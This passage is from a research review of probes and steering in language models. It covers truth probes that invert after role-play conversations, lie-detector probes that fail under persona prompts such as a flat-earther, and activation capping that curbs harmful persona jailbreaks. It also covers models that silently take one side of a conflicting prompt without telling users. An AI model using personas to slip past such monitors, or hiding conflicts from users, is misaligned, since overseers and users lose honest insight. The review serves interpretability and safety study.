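In one conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the scores moved back and forth as Gemma argued each side in turn. In the chakra conversation, adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers also partly reversed the change in scores. A lasting change in the network's stored information would poorly explain such rapid reversals, which Lampinen and colleagues interpret as role-play.

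Stories changed the model's factuality scores much less than the conversations did. The scores hardly changed after the model wrote about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name had somewhat more effect. In these examples, then, reading or writing about an idea affected the scores less than appearing to have asserted it in conversation.

These results come from only a few conversations, and the question sets were probably small. The accuracies for the consciousness questions, 86.4%, 45.5% and 36.4%, are all multiples of 1/22, so there may have been only 22 questions. The right answers to some of them are also disputable, although the chakra conversation largely avoids that problem. The reversals were weaker in Gemma 3 12B, and Gemma 3 4B changed little. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal but answered the harder questions too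 poorly for the researchers to test it further.

### A search without truth labels

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, finds a candidate truth direction without being told which answers are true. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for "Yes" and "No" add up to 1 and are not both near one half. For each question, it minimises

(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

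Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss the same, so the method needs other information to identify which end of the direction means "true".

Lampinen and colleagues ran the search 100 times on Gemma 3 27B and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly. These probes usually did better than chance on all the question sets when no conversation preceded the questions. After the long conversations, they were often at or below chance on questions about the topic, and many also fell below chance on general science questions.

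One reason the method would not resist role-play is that a speaker who consistently asserts falsehoods can satisfy both conditions in the formula as well as one who tells the truth. If the chakra character firmly answers "Yes" where the truth is "No", the probabilities can still add up to 1. But this doesn't explain the failures on general science, because Gemma still answered those questions correctly. Those failures suggest that the search found directions that worked in short prompts but not in long ones.

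### Flat-earthers and lie detectors

The closest later test is in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026). They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B characters whose beliefs contradict reality, including a medieval physician and a *Star Trek* citizen. Most prompts were very short, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Each model answered 1,486 questions in its own turn, once as the character and once as the default assistant. The researchers kept only the questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered falsely, then tested whether probes still ranked the assistant's answers as truer.

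In this comparison, a probe can succeed just by detecting the prompt if each answer follows the prompt that produced it. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. The table gives AUROC for both arrangements. A value below 0.5 means false answers tended to rank above true ones.

| Probe's training data | Llama: own prompts | Llama: shared persona | Gemma 3: own prompts | Gemma 3: shared persona | Gemma 4: own prompts | Gemma 4: shared persona |
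|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| Facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.215 |
| Facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.625 | 0.626 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.931 | 0.547 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.962 | 0.595 | 1.000 | 0.171 |

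The first probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Some of its training examples contain an instruction to answer "No" when the right answer is "Yes", or the reverse. These examples include both answers, each labeled by whether it is actually true, to keep the probe from detecting obedience or the most likely reply instead of truth. None of the training examples involve a role, so the probe's high scores under personas are good evidence that real-world truth remained readable while the models played roles.

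The other probes show how much a probe's training data matter. On Gemma 3, the score of the probe trained on honest and untruthful instructions fell from nearly perfect to 0.201 when the answers shared a persona prompt. Because the model's activations for a given answer and prompt are the same whichever probe is applied, an inverted score can come from the direction a probe has learnt, even when another direction still separates the true and false answers correctly.

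Von Klinski and colleagues tested one likely cause with arithmetic. They asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which follows the rule but is wrong. On Llama, the probe trained on facts in chat format had an AUROC of 0.105, meaning it ranked the wrong answer that followed the rule as truer in about 90% of comparisons. A false reply from a model playing a flat-earther similarly follows instructions, because the prompt asked for that role. Their own probe scored 1.000 on this test, as expected, since its training was designed to remove the problem.

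Probes also fail for reasons other than confounding factors. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for them, but its AUROC was 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Even the best probe had trouble with fictional worlds, and its AUROC fell to 0.693 when Gemma 3 played a British wizard.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes for ordinary truths transferred well to fictional ones, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". This would happen if the probes used a direction that represents whether a statement is correct within its setting. Such a probe would have trouble classifying the claim that a winged horse is a real animal when the speaker lives in a magical world.

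### Which differences could explain the disagreement

The difference in models can't by itself explain why the two studies disagree. Gemma 3 27B showed the reversals in the conversations, yet von Klinski and colleagues could still read real-world truth from it under short persona prompts. It is not known whether Llama 3.3 70B would show a reversal in the chakra conversation.

Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in a user's message, which could affect the result. Playing Darwin may change what the model says about the aether without changing how it assesses a user's claim. Sturgeon and colleagues report that scoring statements in the model's own turn made no significant difference, but the appendix they cite for this covers a different check. Von Klinski and colleagues used the model's own turn, and their best probe didn't invert, so putting statements there probably isn't enough to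 cause a reversal. A direct test would score the same statement in both positions.

Lampinen and colleagues did test the contrast between general facts and the subject of a conversation. With the same context and probe, only the scores for questions about the conversation's subject inverted. But those questions were also less settled than basic science, so either their relevance or their uncertainty could explain the result. In the other two studies, the personas disputed settled facts, and the best probe still separated true from false. This suggests that uncertainty is part of the explanation, but neither of those studies had the model argue about the facts at length.

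Conversation length alone is a weak explanation for these changes. The opposite-day reversal took only three exchanges, and the argument changed the scores from one message to the next. Sturgeon and colleagues' 32 biographical questions lengthened the context without leading the model to represent the persona's errors as true. But those questions gave facts about a person's life, while the chakra conversation repeatedly had the model assert the kind of claim that the probe later scored.

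Repeated assertions could affect more than the model's next answer. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that moving a premise along a truth direction also moved related statements along it. In the chakra conversation, each accepted claim could act as a premise for the next question. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the reversals. Researchers could have Gemma defend a flat Earth for ten turns, then ask the original questions and apply the probes from Lampinen and colleagues and from von Klinski and colleagues.

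The choice of probe probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training closely resembles the later study's orders to answer falsely, because both label answers by real-world truth under an instruction to lie. Both studies also tested Gemma 3 27B. Yet one probe remained accurate under short personas, while the other inverted in long conversations. The best remaining explanations are therefore what the model appears to have said and how settled the topic is. The studies also applied their probes to different tokens, which could matter.

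### Belief, plausibility or the current speaker

In the argument about consciousness, the output of Lampinen and colleagues' probe seemed to track what the current speaker would say. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar result for short factual answers. Its probe was trained on the first turn and then frozen, and the probe's output followed whichever answer Qwen2.5-7B kept in later turns.

The mixture formula is consistent with this. If the conversation gives most of the weight to a character who believes in chakras, a direction associated with the likely next answer will favour that character's claims. The direction will treat general science claims much as before because that character and the default assistant mostly agree about them. But the formula describes outputs, and evidence from von Klinski and colleagues suggests that the activations can contain information about the default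 persona's answer even when the model is about to give a different one.

Plausibility is harder to rule out in Sturgeon and colleagues' study. They argue that their probe was not merely detecting what a persona would endorse, because the direction separating era-believed from era-false statements was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). Ying and colleagues' work weakens that argument by showing that nearly perpendicular directions can still produce related scores. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while a version that accounted for how activations vary explained 98%.

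Wording is another possible source of confusion. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared false and honest uses of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On Llama 3.3 70B, the paper's main persona directions separated the lies from the honest uses no better than random directions did. Another direction, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, separated them on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. Studies of historical personas could use a similar control, with sentences that are true in one character's situation and false in another's.

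Ying and colleagues also tested whether truth directions affect a model's answers. They trained probes on several kinds of truth and lying together and found directions that worked across all of them. But steering Llama 3.3 70B along one of these general directions slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it. A model playing a flat-earther may therefore represent the Earth's real shape in a way that a probe can detect but that has little influence on its reply.

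Steering a model along the same direction can have different effects in different long contexts. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma along a direction that made it more likely to answer "Yes" in an empty context. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "No", while in the consciousness conversation the effect stayed much the same as in the empty context.

Behavioural tests can narrow the possibilities, but *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that different states of belief may produce identical behaviour. A persona that retracts a claim about the aether when told that experts disagree may never have accepted the claim, or may have accepted it and then changed its mind. Sturgeon and colleagues' era-true statements help because the same personas defended most of them under the same challenge. The personas plainly held the era's errors less firmly than its truths,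 though the test can't show whether they held the errors weakly or not at all.

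## Whether two personas can be active at once

Suppose a prompt assigns a model the roles of both buyer and seller, and the model answers as the buyer. The reply doesn't show whether the seller persona affected the model's activations. Researchers can check by measuring activations along persona directions. In this section, coherence refers to these internal states, and the question is whether activations can show two personas at the same point in a reply.

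### From two sets of prompts to one direction

To extract a persona direction, a researcher writes one system prompt that induces a trait and another that suppresses it, then has the model answer the same questions under both. For planning, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, used "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". The direction v is the average activation over replies under the first prompt minus the average over replies under the second.

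Replies that ignore the prompt would distort these averages, so researchers usually filter them out. For each trait, *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions and five wordings of each prompt, and kept only replies that a judge model scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence.

A new activation a then gets a score, its projection onto the direction:

s = (v · a) / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average is (4, 3) under prompts for a risk-taker and (1, −1) under prompts that suppress risk-taking. Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5. The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2. A new reply with an activation of (2, 1) scores (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, which is 44% of the way from the suppressed average to the induced one. An activation of (6, −2) also scores 2, although it is a long way from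 the first, because the projection ignores everything at right angles to v.

This method can't show whether two opposed personas are active at once. If the suppressing prompts describe a risk-avoider, that persona's direction is (−3, −4), and every activation's score on it is the negative of its risk-taker score, so no activation can score high on both. A middling score could mean that neither persona is active, that both are active and cancel out, or that the model is playing a third, moderate character.

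Measuring each persona against the default assistant keeps the two directions from being mirror images of each other. If the default's average is (1, 2), the risk-taker's direction becomes (3, 1) and the risk-avoider's becomes (0, −3). The same activation of (2, 1), measured from the default, scores about 0.6 for the risk-taker and 1 for the risk-avoider.

A single direction can also miss much of a persona. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) reports that persona prompts, including an empathetic and a cynical one, substantially changed how much emotion Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acknowledged in its replies. But the accompanying changes in activations aligned only weakly with the direction for acknowledging emotion.

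Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, extract several directions per persona. They train a classifier to distinguish prompts with the persona instruction from prompts without it, remove the direction it used, and train another on what remains, repeating this until a classifier does no better than chance. On Llama 3 8B, weakening all these directions together lowered the score of an emoji-loving persona by 54%, compared with 17% for a single direction computed as a difference of averages. The single direction was better at weakening a persona that refuses requests (22% against 4%), so more directions don't always give more control. Because the classifiers are trained on the prompts themselves, some of the directions may also reflect the wording of the instruction.

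### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied how a model's many possible personas relate to its default. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. In each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for 1,200 replies. The researchers averaged the activations from the replies that stayed in character, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these role averages varied most.

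Between 4 and 19 of these directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The main direction was very similar in all three models. It ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant lay within 3% of the range from the consultant end. On each of the next nine directions, it lay at least 27% of the range from either end.

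Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default persona minus the average over all fully played roles. The main direction depends partly on which roles the researchers chose, so a list with more office jobs and fewer characters such as ghosts might have produced a different one.

In Qwen 3 32B, the opposed personas *angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the assistant along the axis, although the demon gave harmful answers more often. A researcher who measured only this axis could tell that the model had left its default persona, but not which of the two it was playing.

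Movement along the axis does affect behaviour. Some roles are close enough to the default that models normally play them while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it named the company that developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

They also tested a way to limit such movement, called activation capping:

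h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest score allowed. If τ is 2 and an activation scores 0.5, the formula adds 1.5v, which raises the score to 2. An activation that scores 3 stays the same. Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The test prompts told the models to adopt personas that would comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the result may slightly overstate how well capping works.

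In one conversation with capping, Qwen still accepted the role of an unscrupulous information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested lawful alternatives. The reply therefore drew on both the assigned role and the default assistant's values. An assigned persona and the default persona may often be active together like this.

### What role-play shares with the default assistant

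In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied this overlap in finer detail using sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of about 65,000. Individual features are often easier to interpret than raw activations.

Danilov and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 3 4B and checked their key findings on Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma answered emotional messages as its default assistant and as four assigned personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. It also wrote stories about characters with strong emotions. After filtering, 108 features remained at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. The researchers counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half its highest average in any setting.

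| Features present in both | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Role-play and stories | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The assistant and the personas shared features for some of the assistant's characteristic habits. One feature, which makes the model validate a user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every persona. Another, which makes a speaker describe itself as an AI, was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the persona. Most such features were almost absent from stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-play persona keeps a core associated with the assistant and adds its own traits, while a story character lacks that core.

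Role-play and stories also shared a layer-9 feature. It was active in every story and in at least 97.5% of samples for three of the personas, but in only 4% of assistant samples. For the English teacher, whose style was closest to the assistant's, it was active in 45% of samples. Suppressing the feature made the output read like an assistant attempting to portray a character. The researchers call the state associated with this feature and a related one "Immersive Simulation Mode." This state occasionally appeared under the default persona too, most often when users expressed stress.

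The evidence for a shared core is good for these four personas, but the contrast with stories is less secure. The assistant and the personas replied to largely the same messages from emotional users, so a feature for comforting users might be inactive in stories only because the story requests gave the model nobody to comfort. The core is also small. Across the three layers, only 15 features bring out the assistant when strengthened. The filtering removed features that were about equally active everywhere, so the study can't show how much all speakers have in common.

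These results make it likely that two personas can be active together when one builds on the other, as with a helpful dog that doesn't have to contradict the assistant on anything. But a buyer and a seller have to contradict each other, and a shared core would not determine which of them names the price.

### A prompt for two roles

In *BILLY*, Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more creative by giving it two roles, a creative professional and an environmentalist. They either described both roles in a prompt or extracted a direction for each role, averaged the two and added the result to the activations at layer 20. On 20 questions, they measured how far each method moved the activations along each role's direction, compared with the same model without a system prompt.

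The prompt moved the activations towards the creative professional and away from the environmentalist. Adding the averaged direction moved them towards both personas. Pai and colleagues take this as evidence that prompting fails to activate both personas consistently and that steering can.

The second result follows partly from the arithmetic. Suppose the two directions are (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles and both have length 5. Their average is (3.5, 0.5), which scores 2.5 on each, so adding it must raise both scores at that layer. If the second direction were (−3, −4), the opposite of the first, the average would be (0, 0) and adding it would do nothing. The method can therefore combine different roles but may not work for opposed ones.

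The result for the prompt is more informative, but it needs a control prompt that describes only the environmentalist. Without one, the negative score might mean that the creative role crowded out the environmentalist, or that describing an environmentalist in a prompt doesn't move this model along that direction even on its own.

The published example doesn't match the scores either. When the researchers asked the model to redesign the hospital experience, its reply to the two-role prompt discussed sustainability in analytical language, which sounds more like the environmentalist. This is one answer and the scores are averages, but it is a reason to check the direction against the text before concluding from a low score that a persona is missing.

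The steered answers to the same question suggest that two roles can combine. The environmentalist direction produced community gardens, the creative direction produced a "Bioluminous Biome", and both together produced "Fractal Forests", gardens inside glass domes. A model could write this by blending both roles at every token, or by taking its subject from one role and its vocabulary from the other at different points. An average score can't distinguish the two.

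### A separate layer for each trait

Averaging several directions often weakens their effects. Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, instead add each trait's direction at its own layer and choose the layers again for every token. Their method measures how closely the recent activations at each layer match each trait, relative to that layer's usual level and the other traits, then assigns each trait to the layer where it stands out most.

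The steering method *SYNC* was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral 7B with two groups of undesirable traits. One group had four traits, including seeking power and seeking wealth, and the other had three, including flattery. Testing each trait in both models with two methods of extracting the directions gave 28 comparisons. The score was the slope of a judge model's ratings as the steering grew stronger. *SYNC* scored higher than both averaging and fixed separate layers in 21 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15 of them. For power-seeking in Llama, *SYNC* had a slope of 0.365, compared with 0.216 for fixed layers and 0.026 for averaging. For flattery in Mistral, with the same extraction method, *SYNC* had almost no effect (−0.014), while fixed layers reached 0.299.

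Applying the traits separately therefore seems to reduce interference, but the choice of layers may not explain the whole gain. *SYNC* also adds the averaged directions at every layer while the model reads the prompt, so some of the gain may come from stronger steering. The judge rated each trait on prompts designed for that trait, so the scores don't show whether one reply expressed several traits.

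Wicaksana and colleagues also measured two traits in Llama without steering it, and report that the traits peak at different depths and that these depths swap as the reply goes on. However, their measure subtracts one trait's match from the other's, so it would separate the traits even if they rose together. Suppose the first trait's match is 0.6 at one layer and 0.1 at another, and the second trait's is 0.5 and 0.2. Both traits match better at the first layer, but the measure puts the second trait's peak at the second layer, where it leads by 0.1. The measure is useful for assigning each trait its own layer, but not for finding out whether both are active at the same layer.

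### Shifting personas during reasoning

Herrmann and colleagues looked for several personas within a single piece of reasoning. They extracted directions for eight styles of problem solving, such as an interpreter who restates the question, an explorer who tries out ideas and an arbiter who commits to an answer. They scored the activations on all eight directions at every token and called the record a "polylogue", a conversation among many speakers. They use the term only as a label for the measurements and state that it doesn't imply separate agents or voices in the model.

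On average, the interpreter was strongest at the start and the arbiter at the end, while the explorer and the solver both remained active through the middle. This could mean that several personas were active together, but a single change in the activations can also raise several scores, because the persona directions overlap considerably. In each model, the eight directions were equivalent to only about two to four independent ones.

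The researchers tested whether the activation scores matched the text by having Llama 3.3 70B label each paragraph of reasoning with one persona, then ranking the eight personas by their activation scores for that paragraph. A paragraph counts as 1 if the labelled persona ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/3 if it ranks third, and the table gives the average. Random ranking would average 0.34. The frequency baseline always ranks the personas by how common their labels are. The last two columns show accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test before and after the researchers steered particular paragraphs towards or away from particular personas.

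| Model | Frequency baseline | Activation scores | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

The activation scores beat the frequency baseline on only two of the four models, and for Qwen they were barely better than random. Herrmann and colleagues point out that one paragraph can involve exploring, solving and checking at once, so a single label may understate the agreement. The scores helped predict whether the final answer would be correct, but did not clearly outperform scores on random directions. Steering affected the answers, and in Phi-4-reasoning it did serious damage. The study is evidence that activations change in a regular way as a model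 works through a problem, but it does not show that the directions correspond to distinct personas.

### Several tasks in one prompt

Work on simpler tasks gives clearer evidence that a model can prepare for two things at once. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed worked examples of several tasks in one prompt. One prompt contained addition problems with answers in digits, English, French or Spanish, and ended with "91 + 83" for the model to complete. Llama 3 70B gave 52% probability to one form of the correct answer and between 11% and 22% to each of the other three. The researchers call this task superposition and also found it in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-1.5 72B.

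They then searched the smaller Llama 3 8B for task vectors, activation vectors that represent the task a model has inferred from examples. A mixed prompt produced a vector between those for the separate tasks, and its position reflected the proportion of examples from each task. Inserting an average of two task vectors into the model made both answers likely, but produced more irrelevant output than a mixed prompt did. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) offers a possible mechanism in which each example contributes a signal, the signals add up roughly linearly, and attention determines the weight of each.

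The superposition usually ends once the model has produced its first token, and the model continues with one task. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse. The mixture formula predicts it, because a first token in French is strong evidence for the French task. Two personas might behave the same way, both affecting the probabilities before the reply begins and one taking over after a few words. That could explain the one-sided replies common under opposed personas, but not replies that compromise throughout.

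In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found something close to the mixture formula inside small networks. They trained one on sequences of rolls from biased dice, so it had to infer which die was in use. Its activations were close to a weighted average of one vector per die, and the weights closely followed the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. When the researchers changed those averaging weights directly, the network's predictions moved towards the matching mixture.

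They also applied the method to personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 statements by one of three personas and fitted the model's activation at the end of the prompt as a mixture of the three persona vectors. That persona's weight rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128, and the other two weights fell to near zero. They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

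This is promising evidence that language models represent weights over personas, but every prompt contained only one persona's statements. The fit also forces the weights to add up to 1, so one persona's weight can rise only if the total for the others falls. Yan and colleagues did not change these weights in the language models, so the causal evidence comes only from the small networks. Their method could easily be extended to prompts that mix statements from two opposed personas in different proportions. Even then, equal weights might mean only that the model is unsure who is speaking, not that it is combining both characters.

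### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published activation measurements for a model told to be two opposed personas with equal authority. The studies of simultaneous activation use roles that differ but aren't opposed, traits that go together, or tasks that don't involve a character. The behavioural studies of opposed personas did not measure activations.

The missing experiment is practical because three of the five models that Lee and colleagues tested in *Silent Arbitration* have public weights: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. A researcher could extract each persona's direction relative to the default assistant, then record both scores at every token under each persona alone, the opposed pair and a compatible pair. The single-persona runs would provide the control that *BILLY* lacks, and the compatible pair would show how the scores behave when two personas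 are active without conflict.

If the model picks one persona, only that persona's score should be high from the start of the reply. If the personas compete, both scores should be high at first, and then one should fall. If the reply presents the two sides in turn, the scores should alternate, and if it blends them, both scores should be high on the same tokens.

High scores for both personas would not be enough to show that both are active, because the prompt describes both characters and the activations may reflect its wording. The researcher would also have to weaken the direction of the persona that seems not to have shaped the reply. If the buyer's reply then became more one-sided, the seller persona had been influencing it. If nothing changed, the seller score probably reflected only the prompt's wording, or the direction had missed the part of the persona that affected the reply.

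## What each kind of test can measure

In this section, coherence means agreement between a model's answers, and much of the difficulty in measuring it is deciding which answers should agree. A contradiction probe relies on a relation that holds whatever the model's opinions are. For example, if a token must be either red or blue, the probabilities of the two colours must add up to 1, so the experimenter knows in advance which pairs of answers would conflict. A conflicting-persona test has no such relation to check answers against. When a prompt assigns a model the roles of both buyer and seller, no reply can fully satisfy it, so the experimenter can only record how the model handles the conflict.

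### Obedience as a rival explanation

When a prompt asks for conflicting characters, a contradiction probe can't distinguish incoherence from obedience. Suppose a prompt tells a model to be both the buyer and the seller of a used car, and its reply calls the price too high in one paragraph and a bargain in the next. The probe would count this as a failure, but a model with settled views about the car might write the same reply to comply with the prompt. The high ratings that some models gave to their own contradictory identities are ambiguous in the same way, because the system prompt had assigned those identities.

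Obedience to the prompt doesn't fully excuse a reply in two voices in *Silent Arbitration*, because its double prompts also told the model to answer as one person.

A better way to separate the explanations is to ask questions on which the two characters would agree. A buyer and a seller disagree about what a car is worth, but they have no reason to disagree about how many doors it has. If the model says four doors as the buyer and two as the seller, it has contradicted itself in a way the prompt didn't require. Lee and colleagues chose tasks in which a reply could lean towards either persona, which suits a study of which side a model takes but leaves out this kind of question.

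If the model is only obeying the instruction, the conflict should also end when the instruction is removed. If the model still undervalues the car after a neutral prompt replaces the double one, something other than the current instruction must be affecting its answer.

### Passing every probe while taking sides

A model can also pass every contradiction probe and still mislead the user. For example, a model whose prompt names both a buyer and a seller of a car might answer every question as the buyer. It would say that the price is too high, deny that the price is fair and refuse a bet that the car will sell for more. These answers are consistent, but a user who wanted neutral advice would never learn that the prompt had also named a seller. Lee and colleagues found that models often leave such conflicts unmentioned.

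A contradiction probe would reward the wrong behaviour under a double prompt. Dominance would score well because the whole reply comes from one point of view, while separation, which tells the user more, would score badly because it presents two. Training a model to do well on such a probe might therefore teach it to pick one side without telling the user.

Consistency can also rise because a persona has become simpler. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) measured whether simulated users showed the same traits across differently structured tests. Personas built from extracted profiles were more consistent than those built from raw dialogue. Extraction may have made scattered information easier to use, or discarded individual details and left a character easier to play. The paper concludes that higher consistency doesn't imply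 greater fidelity to the original conversation.

### Controls

Both kinds of test need a measure of how the model behaves without the conflict. For personas, this means testing each one alone on the same model. Reusens and colleagues identify three influences on consistency: the assigned persona, the stereotypes attached to it and the model's default persona. The relative strength of these influences may differ between models, so each model needs its own baseline.

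In Lee and colleagues' market pair, Llama 3.1 8B's counter-offers averaged 74% of the asking price when it played only the buyer and 96% when it played only the seller. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 58% and 86%. An offer of 80% under the double prompt would therefore be closer to the buyer average for Llama but closer to the seller average for Gemma.

The noise floor should also be measured separately for each model and wording. Lee and colleagues paraphrased only the "both A and B" prompt, and this shifted the mix of answers by a distance of 0.023 in the steadiest of the five models and 0.075 in the least steady. The other prompts may have different floors. Swapping the order of the personas moved the average stance by 0.298 points with the "both A and B" prompt but by only 0.025 with the prompt that gave each persona its own label.

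A compatible pair, such as a buyer who is also a gardener, shows how much of a change comes from adding any second character. This effect could be large. *Principled Personas* (2025) gave models personas with irrelevant attributes, such as a name or a colour, and found significant effects on performance in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the attribute. Without a compatible pair, an experimenter could mistake this general sensitivity for a response to the conflict.

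Contradiction probes need controls for the wording of the question. Imel and Qi included one in their two-outcome worlds by replacing "blue" with "not red". The two descriptions are equivalent when red and blue are the only options, so comparing a model's answers to them separates trouble with the word "not" from trouble with complementary probabilities.

A model that tends to agree with any statement can also appear to contradict itself. *CAPE* (2025) compared models' answers to 38 pairs of similar personality statements and 73 pairs of opposed ones, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models were consistent on the similar pairs but did poorly on the opposed ones. A model that agreed with every statement would pass every similar pair and fail every opposed one, so this pattern is only weak evidence that the models hold conflicting views of themselves.

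Yes-or-no probes have the advantage that they can be scored without a judge model. Two versions of *Silent Arbitration* show how much the labelling can affect results. In one, the share of replies that stated the conflict was 50 percentage points higher for the direct question than for the tasks. In the other, Lee and colleagues labelled both kinds of reply in a separate pass with a single judge prompt, and the gap was 26 points (33% against 7%).

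Some scores are less sensitive to the choice of judges. In the study of simulated users, adding two more judges changed the scores by 0.019 on average and left the ranking essentially the same. A second judge is a useful check, but a sample labelled by people is better because judges can share a mistake.

Finally, a test should report errors and contradictions separately, which the family consistency score used by Gu and Chen does not do.

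### Systematic and random error

One way to separate them is to ask the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a systematic part, which remains when they average over repeated runs, and a random part, which varies from run to run:

error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is variance divided by error. If a model's code passes a certain test in a share p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). A model that passes nine times in ten has an error of 0.10 and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 90%. A model that passes once in ten has the same variance but an error of 0.90, so its error-incoherence is 10%. Over many tests of one task, the measure equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass on a fresh run.

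Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors became. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers split the runs on each science question and programming task into shorter and longer halves. The longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

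The effect of model size was less clear. On easy general knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be more random, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the random part of its error in proportion to the number of answers and left the systematic part unchanged.

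The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure would count a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same answer. It also argues that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger. In the comments, one of the researchers accepted the point about the broken model but disputed the reading of the size results, and stressed that the measure describes how errors divide, not how many there are. Another reply from the team suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency".

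A single pass-or-fail test measures only the pass rate, which rises automatically as a model improves. It does not measure whether the answers within one conversation agree.

The random part can also have several causes. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that it combines at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies. In a persona study, two runs might differ because the model adopted another character, reasoned differently or happened to draw an unlikely token. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) offers a way to separate such causes by fitting a statistical model that divides the variation in error among the language model, the prompt, the item, the case under assessment and their combinations. A persona study could do the same with persona, wording, order and run.

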